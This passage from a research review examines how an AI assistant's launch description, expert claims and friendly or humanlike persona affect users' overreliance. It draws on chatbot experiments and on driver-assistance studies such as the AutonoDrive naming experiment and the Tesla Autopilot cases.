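One person in the last group recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer everything correctly, which is what contrast theory would predict. But some others seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a false answer. People who say they have lost trust may also keep using ChatGPT as before.

### When the claim is partly true

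An expert claim causes overreliance only where it exceeds the assistant's real ability. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check an answer, checking always catches an error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. If p is the chance that an answer is right, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 60 > 5

so it pays whenever the assistant is right less than about 92 percent of the time. Suppose also that the assistant is much better at arithmetic than at local tax rules.

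| Type of question | Answers that are right | Average loss without checking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98% | 1.2 minutes | Don't check |
| Local tax rules | 70% | 18 minutes | Check |

Ian has read that the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, so he expects to lose 3 minutes per unchecked answer and never checks. Jo has read that it is right 80 percent of the time, so she expects to lose 12 minutes and always checks. If nine of every ten questions are about arithmetic, the 95 percent figure is accurate overall, but Ian still relies too much on the assistant for tax questions.

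Over ten questions, Ian loses an average of 28.8 minutes to errors. Jo, who was given the modest description, avoids those errors but spends 50 minutes checking. Someone who knew to check only the tax answer would lose 15.8 minutes. Telling people where an assistant is weak would therefore help them more than describing it as more or less capable overall.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic was risky mainly because of the word "any". The best assistants of late 2026 are far more capable than the models Steyvers tested, so a description that was exaggerated a few years ago may now be fair for many tasks. But in November 2026, Jones and colleagues still described performance as often inconsistent and unpredictable. An assistant that improved at arithmetic would not give Ian safer tax answers, and he might doubt them less.

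People may also give a better assistant more important work, which raises the accuracy it needs before skipping checks is reasonable. If a wrong answer wastes ten hours instead of one, a five-minute check is worthwhile until the assistant is right more than 99 percent of the time.

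## Does presenting an assistant as a friend or a person make people less careful?

Meta compared talking to Muse with messaging another person, and OpenAI advertised Dots with plush characters. If people doubt a friend less readily than a machine, friendly introductions like these could lead them to accept more errors, even without any claim about accuracy. Most researchers who have studied this question changed how an assistant talked, and few changed only what people heard about it beforehand.

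### Why people treat machines as human

*On seeing human* (2007), by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, sets out the theory summarised in the opening section. According to the theory, people anthropomorphise more when ideas about humans come readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict what something will do, and when they lack company. A small resemblance can be enough to make a machine seem human. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples.

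People may call a printer that keeps jamming "stubborn" because they want to understand it, a motive that *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* calls effectance motivation. The word at least gives them a way to think about when the printer will jam next.

If the theory is right, lonely people should respond more strongly to a human name or face. New users may too, because they understand the product least. But a machine can seem human without a face or voice, as ELIZA did to some people through typed questions alone.

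### Why a friend might get less scrutiny

People may assume that a friendly assistant means well and stop looking for mistakes, although good intentions do not prevent errors. In the mental-health experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who read that a chatbot was caring rated its advice higher. But seeing an assistant as human does not automatically make users careless, because they distrust many people too.

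People may also feel rude doubting someone friendly. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people applied politeness norms to computers. Politeness is more likely to stop people from challenging an assistant in the conversation than from checking its answers elsewhere, because a user can look something up in another window without offending anyone.

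Finally, people may find a friendly assistant so easy to ask that they stop asking anyone else. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied people who asked chatbots for advice over a week, and found that they ended up more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any human source. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations for friends, 0.66 for subject-matter experts and 1.26 for acquaintances. Personalising the chatbot did not change how comfortable people were asking it, so their comfort may not depend on whether the chatbot seems to know them. Someone who no longer asks a pharmacist as well loses a second opinion, even though being comfortable with a chatbot is not the same as being careless.

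In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. Each person saw answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

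Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some always checked and others never did. The chatbot's warmth didn't clearly change who checked, but people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Warmth seems to have made errors more persuasive, and the researchers suspect this happens mostly when people are unsure.

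Participants earned 10 pence per question whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to work hard. Checking with another AI predicted higher accuracy, but checking with an ordinary web search did not.

### Four chatbots with the same advice

Evidence that a friendly presentation can be risky comes from rural Rajasthan, India, where community health workers known as ASHAs support pregnant women and newborns in their own villages. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot. The workers were all women, with nearly 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a large language model before.

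All four versions gave the same advice but attributed it differently. The table shows their answers to a question about when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis. Each version also had its own name, picture and welcome message. The peer-story version was named "ASHA-Friend-Bot" and showed a health worker, while the official one was named "Health-Dept-Bot" and showed the department's emblem.

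| Version | Source it gave for the advice | Times workers preferred it, out of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 22 |
| Peer statistics | 84 percent of ASHAs in the local area | 36 |
| Peer story | Radhika, an ASHA in the area | 53 |
| Official | Health Department guidelines | 11 |

Each worker compared two pairs of versions and chose her favourite in each pair. Many said the peer-story version felt like talking to a colleague, and some said they could ask it about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. One said she had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 other workers for typing 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. Another said the official version felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me".

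Wadhwa and colleagues then showed each worker four mock-up conversations and asked whether she would follow the advice. Two concerned routine matters with a clear answer, such as the timing of a vaccine. The other two were ambiguous because official protocol clashed with local circumstances, for example when a woman wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. About half of the advice was wrong. The researchers defined

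calibrated trust = P(follow | correct advice) − P(follow | incorrect advice)

where P is the proportion of answers that workers said they would follow. This is the same difference in acceptance rates that separated Ben from Ana in the opening example, and the table gives it in percentage points. The counts below are the ones that match the percentages in the paper.

| Version | Clear: right advice followed | Clear: wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust | Ambiguous: right advice followed | Ambiguous: wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
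|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 26 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 32 |
| Peer statistics | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 30 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | −9 |
| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | −15 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | −6 |
| Official | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 81 | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 82 |

Workers said they would follow nearly every answer from the peer-story version, whether it was correct or wrong. With the official version, they followed about nine in ten correct answers and rejected 23 of the 25 wrong ones. They were much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones with the official version, even though they liked it least.

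The groups were tiny, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In the ambiguous cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of following wrong advice is 79 to 100 percent for the peer-story version and 0.2 to 34 percent for the official one. These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparisons with the plain version are less certain. In the clear cases, the odds of following wrong advice were about seven times higher with the peer-story version than with the plain one, but the interval runs from 1.3 to 40 times. The paper repeats these regression estimates for the ambiguous cases, although they match only the counts for the clear ones. The negative scores are also weak evidence, since the −6 in the ambiguous cases comes from one worker who rejected a correct answer.

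In interviews, workers explained that a story about a colleague felt like confirmation. One said of a routine question, "I didn't stop to think. It was just a quick yes." The chatbot told another that children who miss the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot added that another ASHA had given the same advice, so she assumed she had missed an update. But a worker who already knew the right answer said of the official version that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared".

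### Is authority the greater danger?

In Rajasthan, the assistant's official voice reminded workers of their training and led them to compare its advice with what they had learned. The friendly voice reassured them, which made them less likely to catch its errors. This is the opposite of what we might expect, given that people tend to defer to authority. The workers also liked the friendly version more, so a company that chose between the two by asking users which they preferred would have picked the riskier one.

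The experiment does not show that oracle framing is safe, partly because the official version's errors may have been easier to spot. In the case of the family that objected, the official version wrongly said that Health Department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist, which a trained worker could recognise as false. The peer-story version said that a colleague had stopped trying to persuade a family. This was bad advice, but the story could easily be true, and the worker had no way to refute it. Someone without medical training might accept a false claim about guidelines because it sounded official.

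A health department is also a different kind of authority from an AI "expert on everything". ASHAs know what the department expects of them and have had years to learn when its rules don't work in a village. Most people have no similar experience to help them judge a chatbot's claim to expertise.

Trusting colleagues is usually sensible, too. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that other ASHAs often know better than distant officials which solutions a family will accept. A chatbot that imitates a colleague can win the same trust without having local experience or answering to anyone. The danger therefore comes less from friendliness than from a false claim to belong to a group people have good reason to trust. A cute character such as a plush toy involves no such false claim, so it may be much less risky than an invented colleague.

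The researchers suggest combining the two voices, for instance by telling a story about a colleague and then citing the guideline she followed, but they did not test this. If the citation were wrong, the story might make it more convincing.

### Humanlike words, voices and pronouns

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) changed only the description, whereas the Rajasthan experiment changed both the introduction and the answers. The study used short pitches for 16 fictional products, such as a personal assistant, a drone and a legal adviser, each written in a humanlike and a technical version. The humanlike versions used words that suggested the product thinks, acts independently, has a brain or holds a conversation.

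The 954 participants saw pairs of products, one described in humanlike terms and the other in technical terms, and chose which they would trust more. When people considered using the products themselves, they chose the one described in humanlike terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 percent, which is within the range expected by chance if the wording had no effect. The result was almost the same when people judged which product would give its users better output.

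One exception was personal assistants, the kind of product that companies now launch. When asked about personal use, people chose the humanlike wording for these about 56 percent of the time. It did equally well for systems that make recommendations. Both preferences appeared in two rounds of the survey, although the researchers used different kinds of humanlike wording in each. With so many comparisons, one or two could still be due to chance. People aged 61 to 65 were the only age group with a strong overall preference for humanlike descriptions.

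Even if the preference for humanlike assistants is real, it is small. Participants also chose between products that did different things, and many said they picked the one that would do less harm if it failed. These differences could easily have hidden a modest effect of wording. More importantly, nobody used the products, so the survey measured initial trust and not whether anyone checked an answer.

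Cohn and colleagues tested two humanlike features during use: a voice and the word "I". They had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers as text, but some people also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some participants and "Here's what the system found" for others.

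The voice led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more human, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and its answers as more accurate. But the voice did not affect how trustworthy they found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers. The word "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" may suggest an expert in answers about medicines and a personal opinion in answers about careers.

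People who found the chatbot more human also rated it as more trustworthy, yet the voice made it seem more human without raising its trustworthiness rating. The voice's effect on human-likeness may have been too small to change trust. Alternatively, some people may give high ratings to everything, which would produce a correlation even if human-likeness had no effect on trust. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations if they only survey people about how human and how trustworthy an assistant seems.

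In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analysed the same two features by age among 1,530 participants. Gen Z participants, aged 18 to 26, found the chatbot less human than older generations did and trusted it less. The voice increased perceived accuracy in every generation, so growing up with chatbots does not seem to protect people from its effect. As before, the chatbot's use of "I" made no general difference.

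### When warmth does not increase trust

*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same researchers as *The Decision to Verify*, had different results. It asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. The participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Its warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. The assistant also tailored its explanations to some people's work or hobbies and gave others general explanations.

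Between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed this share. The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

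In the budget experiment described in the opening section, trust in the assistant's competence predicted reliance, but emotional trust, which is closer to what a friendly presentation might create, did not. However, the researchers measured trust after people had decided, so some participants may have called the assistant competent to justify having followed it. The budget decision also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured deference to an AI over experts but not overreliance.

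The effect may be weak partly because assistants already seem friendly, so a friendlier launch may not change much. People rated even the neutral versions 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, which is above the midpoint.

The effect of human-likeness also varies between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The second, with 2,400 people in six of those countries, varied how human the chatbot seemed. The most human version had a human name and picture, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed empathy. The least human version had a robot picture and stuck to facts.

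Overall, people rated the most human version about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but no more competent or intelligent. Trust did not rise everywhere, whether researchers measured it with questions or with a game that had real rewards. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another, so a global company can't assume that a friendly launch will have the same effect in Brazil as in Japan.

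People in these experiments also judged how human the chatbot seemed mostly by how the conversation went. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people what had made it seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 percent the speed of the replies. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned warmth. If people decide how human an assistant is by using it, a friendly introduction may soon matter less than the product itself.

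*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) found that, among 115 University of Edinburgh students, those who saw ChatGPT as more human were not significantly more likely to trust it. Trust had a correlation of 0.135 with human-likeness, compared with 0.551 with perceived expertise. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link with human-likeness. About two-thirds of the students studied computer science, so they may have been less easily impressed than most users. One interviewee said, "Any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it."

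Some studies find a larger effect. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations and found that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) all predicted trust. A design review, *Humanizing Machines* (2025), also cites evidence that emotional language and the use of "I" can make answers more credible. It warns that these features also raise expectations, so a failure can make people angrier, much as Siri's jokes made some users less forgiving.

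Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measured different things. A friendly manner may improve an assistant's ratings without changing people's decisions, or it may make them more likely to accept a wrong answer even if they report the same level of trust. Only *The Decision to Verify* and the Rajasthan experiment counted how often people went along with wrong answers from differently presented chatbots, and both found that friendliness led people to accept more of them. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but the two experiments involved only 260 people in total.

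### A friendly launch or a friendly persona?

Most of these experiments varied the assistant's persona, which people encountered in every answer, whereas they may read a launch post only once. The table separates persona from launch framing and includes the two earlier experiments that came closest to testing a friendly launch.

| Study | What the researchers varied | When people encountered it | Main outcome |
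|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Wording of a product description | Before use, but nobody used the product | Choice of which product to trust |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Warmth and competence of a metaphor | Before a live conversation | Ratings and willingness to cooperate |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | The chatbot's supposed motives | Before a live conversation | Ratings of trust and advice |
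| Wadhwa and colleagues | Name, picture, welcome message and wording of answers | In the introduction and every answer | Whether workers would follow advice |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice and pronoun | In every answer | Ratings and intention to check |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth of the conversation | Throughout use | Checking and agreement |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Warmth and tailoring | Throughout use | Confidence in experts and decision |
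| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, picture, tone and response speed | Throughout use | Ratings and a trust game |

None of these experiments tested whether a friendly introduction alone makes people accept more of an ordinary assistant's errors. The evidence on wrong advice comes from chatbots that were friendly, or told stories about colleagues, in every reply.

Researchers would have to vary an assistant's introduction and persona separately to find out how much the launch matters. Suppose people accept 40 percent of the assistant's errors when both are plain and 65 percent when both are friendly. Those two figures don't show how much of the 25-point increase comes from each. If a friendly introduction alone raised the figure to 45 percent and a friendly persona alone raised it to 60 percent, the launch would account for 5 of the 25 points. A company that rewrote its launch post but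 kept the friendly persona would then remove only a fifth of the increase in accepted errors.

The two are hardest to separate when part of the introduction stays on the screen. Muse users, for example, keep seeing the name and avatar they chose for their agent at the start, so the name could influence them long after they have forgotten the launch post.

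## What do drivers learn from the name and first description of a driver-assistance system?

Most experiments on friendly assistants changed the assistant's replies along with its introduction. Driver-assistance researchers can more easily separate the effect of the introduction from that of the system's behavior, because they can put everyone in the same car and change only the system's name and the training drivers receive. They can also film drivers' hands and feet instead of asking how much they trust the system, and some have followed drivers for weeks. Drivers who rely on a system for more than it can do may crash.

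A car with partial automation, also called Level 2, can steer and control its own speed at the same time under certain conditions. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

### One car, two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, taught 90 people who had never driven with partial automation to use a Cadillac equipped with it. The researchers hid the car's logos and the system's real name, Super Cruise. They told half the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was called "DriveAssist". Within each group, a third read a glossy booklet, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a highway.

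Both versions gave the same safety information and made no false claims. The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do and how much work it saved. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and used both hands to unscrew a water bottle. The AutonoDrive narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. This setup is closer to a real launch than Kosch's puzzle experiments, in which the AI did not exist.

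Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. They differed much more over what the car could do. Singer and Jenness described 18 situations and asked whether the system would control the car's speed and keep it in its lane without help. The AutonoDrive group was reliably more confident in seven of them, including slowing down for a toll booth, which the system could not do, and its answers leaned the same way in the other 11. If the materials had made no difference, about one of the 18 comparisons would have shown a reliable difference by chance.

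The AutonoDrive group was also more confident in all eight situations that could end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane. In most of these, the system probably would not have done enough to avoid a crash. The group was more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual, too. So people could state the rule about paying attention and still be wrong about what would happen if they didn't pay attention.

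Everyone then drove about 31 miles of highway, using the system for around 35 minutes with a researcher in the passenger seat. Cameras recorded their hands and feet, and the researchers analysed four two-minute stretches.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% of the time | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% of the time | 88% |
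| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% of the time | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 6% of drivers | 23% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars at the sides | 84% of drivers | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to cars behind | 89% of drivers | 69% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% of drivers | 42% |

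The figures for hands and feet show that emphasis alone can change drivers' behaviour, an effect few of the chatbot experiments were able to test. But Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so keeping them off for longer shows greater reliance, not necessarily overreliance. Both groups also used the system for more than 90 percent of the route and drove at about the same speed.

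The five-second figure comes from a handover near the end of the outward leg, when the car gave back control without advance notice, sounding a beep and flashing a red light on the wheel. Singer and Jenness had set four seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and at that limit the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same title (2020) nevertheless lists the slower responses beyond five seconds among its key findings. That difference is eight or nine drivers in one group against two in the other. The researchers also often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest response times, and some drivers may have been waiting for the expert beside them to react. The result therefore only weakly suggests that the AutonoDrive materials slowed drivers' responses.

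The type of training affected the handover. People who had ridden along for a demonstration were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who had read the booklet and 49 percent for those who had watched the video. Yet their beliefs about the system hardly differed from the other groups', so a questionnaire about capabilities would have missed most of the demonstration's effect. They may have learned to relax by watching someone else relax in the driver's seat, but they had also spent longer seeing the system work.

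### Confidence rose on an uneventful drive

Singer and Jenness expected the two groups' beliefs to move closer together once people had used the system. The beliefs did converge somewhat, but differences remained in five of the 18 control situations and three of the eight possible collisions. The gap over collisions narrowed because the careful DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight, while the overconfident AutonoDrive group did not detectably change.

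Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. After the drive, 62 percent believed this, although the system would not slow down. The AutonoDrive group also became more confident about heavy rain and snow, despite having driven only in dry daylight.

This is probably because almost nothing on the road tested these beliefs. Traffic was light, and the system worked well apart from some handovers. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive improved people's opinion of the whole system, including abilities they had not seen. Half an hour of use therefore did little to correct the impression left by the first description, and reinforced parts of it.

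Recognising that a name was exaggerated did not seem to stop people from overestimating the system either. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent thought the name overstated what the system could do, yet the group still overestimated it. But this comparison is between whole groups, so the people who thought the name was exaggerated may not have been the ones who overestimated the system.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from the effects of the pictures, wording and tone of voice, which changed with it. It does suggest that training can correct the impression left by a first description. The recruitment advertisement said that the car could accelerate, brake and stay in its lane without the driver steering, and many people arrived expecting it to drive itself. After the training, nearly all of them understood that it could not. They learned this before driving the car, from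 detailed instruction that few buyers get. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom described safety systems inadequately or inaccurately.

### From a trusting introduction to a crash

In a German simulator study that Singer and Jenness also describe, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tested what happens when a driver has to intervene. Their 40 participants drove for 17 minutes with conditional automation (Level 3), which lets drivers look away until they have to take over. Some had read an introduction designed to raise their trust in the system, and others one designed to lower it. Between events, participants had another task to do.

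The introductions had a moderate effect on how much trust people reported. People who read the trust-raising version spent less time looking at the road or the instruments and more time on the other task. When everyone had to take over to avoid an obstacle, this group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 32 metres in that time. Six people in this group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

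No chatbot experiment has traced the effect of a written description this far, first on attention and then on an accident. The accident was simulated, however, and people may look up more often when the danger is real. The drivers also weren't breaking any rule, because Level 3 allows them to look away. Seventeen minutes is too short to show whether the introduction would still have mattered a month later.

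Reported trust may not be the best measure of a description's effect. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), a study of 26 drivers, found that drivers' mental model of a cruise control system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. A study this small could have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, a driver who knows exactly which situations a system fails in can be ready to react in those and trust it in others.

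Drivers' behaviour can also change more slowly than the trust they report. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led 42 people to start with too much or too little trust in the system, then showed them 30 videos of situations in which a driver might have to take over. The participants' stated trust soon matched the system's actual accuracy, but their behaviour still reflected their initial trust. They were watching videos, not driving, but the result suggests that a questionnaire alone may not show whether a first impression has worn off.

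### Six weeks with a flattering description

Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed drivers over a longer period as they used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. According to the doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, each of 51 people read one of three descriptions of the same system, then drove the same 56 kilometres of highway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

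| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Rose steadily | Took care in risky situations from the start |
| Flattering, with real problems left out | Fell steadily and ended lowest | Took care only after meeting each problem |
| Too critical, with problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Became less careful by the second drive |

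To measure attention, the researchers gave people a visual task to do while driving. A pause in the task showed that the driver expected trouble.

Everyone's beliefs about the system moved towards those of the accurately informed group. People who had read the flattering description ended up understanding the system roughly correctly and trusting it less than anyone else did. The accurately informed drivers met the same failures, but their trust kept rising because they had known what to expect. Khadpe's travel chatbot produced the same kind of contrast in a single rating, whereas here it grew over several weeks.

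Overselling the system therefore gained the company a little extra trust at the start but lost it more later. The dangerous period for drivers was before the first failure, when those given the flattering description had no reason to look up from their other task. Their falling trust afterwards was probably not a safety problem in itself, because they had learned when to pay attention. It could still have led to underreliance, with drivers switching the system off in situations it handled well, but the researchers measured trust and acceptance, not how often people would choose to use the system.

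These results seem to contradict those of Singer and Jenness, whose drivers became more confident in abilities the system lacked. But driving experience corrects a description only where drivers encounter the system's failures. The simulator route contained the failures that the flattering description had left out, so drivers could compare the description with what they saw. Singer and Jenness's drivers used a real highway, where they met few of the situations that the questionnaire asked about.

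### Warnings that nothing confirms

The people who read the overly critical description gradually forgot its false warnings about problems that never occurred. More worryingly, drivers also forgot true warnings when they didn't encounter the problems described.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Their trust rose and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. But limitations they had read about and never encountered tended to disappear from their mental model of the system.

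Learning, trust and acceptance followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, in which most of the change comes early. If d(n) is how far trust is below its final level after n drives, then

d(n) = d(1) × n^(−b)

where b sets the speed of learning. Suppose b is 1 and trust is 40 points below its final level after the first drive. It would be 20 points below after the second, 8 after the fifth and 4 after the tenth. (These numbers are an illustration and not the researchers' estimates.) Beggiato and colleagues advise reminding drivers of limitations from time to time, since the manual's warnings faded even as trust settled at a high level.

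Drivers may rarely see a true warning confirmed. Suppose a limitation causes trouble on one drive in 200. About 95 percent of drivers will not have encountered it after ten drives, and 61 percent still will not have after 100. To most of them, the warning looks exactly like the false ones that Beggiato and Krems invented. Given what they have seen, it is reasonable for them to forget the warning until the limitation causes trouble.

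The road study had only 15 drivers, and all of them read the same manual, so it can't show whether a more flattering introduction would have had a lasting effect. It does show that a full and honest description doesn't protect drivers permanently.

### The name Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver's attention, but it shares its name with a plane's autopilot, which suggests a machine that can be left to do the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them which company made each one or what it could do (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Forty-eight percent said they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other systems. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using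 Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

One of the other names was Super Cruise, the system in Singer and Jenness's Cadillac. It was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it tracked their eyes instead. Tesla called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature" in its manual. People who knew only the names therefore misjudged which of the two systems allowed hands-off driving.

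Some respondents probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered partly from news stories or Tesla's reputation, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the word. It also measured what people thought was safe, not what they did. IIHS mentions three fatal Tesla crashes, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. US investigators cited overreliance as a factor in one fatal crash, according to Singer and Jenness, and a member of the investigating board worried that the name might lead drivers to stop paying attention. Neither the survey nor the crashes show how many of those drivers would have behaved differently if the system had a less suggestive name. By the time of a crash, an owner may also have had months of uneventful driving, which Singer and Jenness's results suggest could raise confidence even without the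 name's influence.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department objected to the marketing as a whole as well as the names. Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

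A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026, the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and so would keep its dealer licence. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

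In October 2026, Tesla went further in Europe and renamed that system "Tesla Assisted Driving", after Germany had called the old name misleading. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla kept the old name in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to win European approval. Researchers could compare drivers who know the system by different names, but they would struggle to separate the effect of the name from the effects of different roads, traffic laws and what drivers had already heard about Tesla.

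Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a US federal appeals court would not let buyers sue Tesla as a group, because nobody had proved that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement on its website. Anyone measuring the effect of a real launch, for a car or a chatbot, also has to find out what each person saw.

### From cars to chatbots

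The most useful lesson for chatbots is that a description can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, so checking it for errors would not reveal the problem. The AutonoDrive materials included all of the system's limitations, but the narrator hurried through them. ChatGPT's 2022 launch post had a similar structure, opening with impressive samples and listing the faults further down.

Some chatbot users probably resemble the drivers who knew their own role but misjudged the car. They may know that a chatbot can make mistakes but still believe that it looks up every reference it gives, and a general warning about mistakes doesn't correct that belief.

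Personal agents such as Muse and Dots resemble partial automation more than a question-and-answer chatbot does, because they act while their users supervise. Telling users they are in control is much like telling drivers they must watch the road. Nearly all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study understood that they had to watch the road, but many still expected the car to prevent crashes that it could not.

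Cars are a less useful comparison for what happens after a failure. When a car returns control to the driver, it flashes a light and either beeps or vibrates the seat. A chatbot that invents a court case gives no such signal, and its answer may look like a correct one. A driver also has an immediate, physical reason to keep watching, while a chatbot user may not suffer the consequences of an error for weeks. But the user can usually take ten minutes to check an answer, whereas a driver has a few seconds to react.

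Suppose Kai's assistant gets one answer in 20 wrong and he notices only a tenth of its errors, or about one in every 200 answers. After 100 questions he will have received about five wrong answers, but there is a 61 percent chance that he won't have noticed any of them. If he hasn't, the assistant will seem error-free to him, and he will have as little reason to remember a warning as a driver who has never experienced a limitation described in the manual.

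Kai's trust may therefore rise over the weeks, as it did among drivers who met no failures, even if the launch oversold the assistant. Beggiato and Krems found that trust fell steadily after a flattering description, but this decline depends on people noticing what the description left out. None of these driving studies compared visible failures with hidden ones, so we need evidence from language models to tell whether their users' first impressions last longer when errors are hidden.

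## How long does a first impression of an assistant last?

A first impression of an assistant can last through one sitting, through weeks of use, or past the release of a new version. Researchers need separate evidence for each of these. Someone might forget a slogan within days but still avoid asking an assistant about tax two years later because an old version got a tax question wrong.

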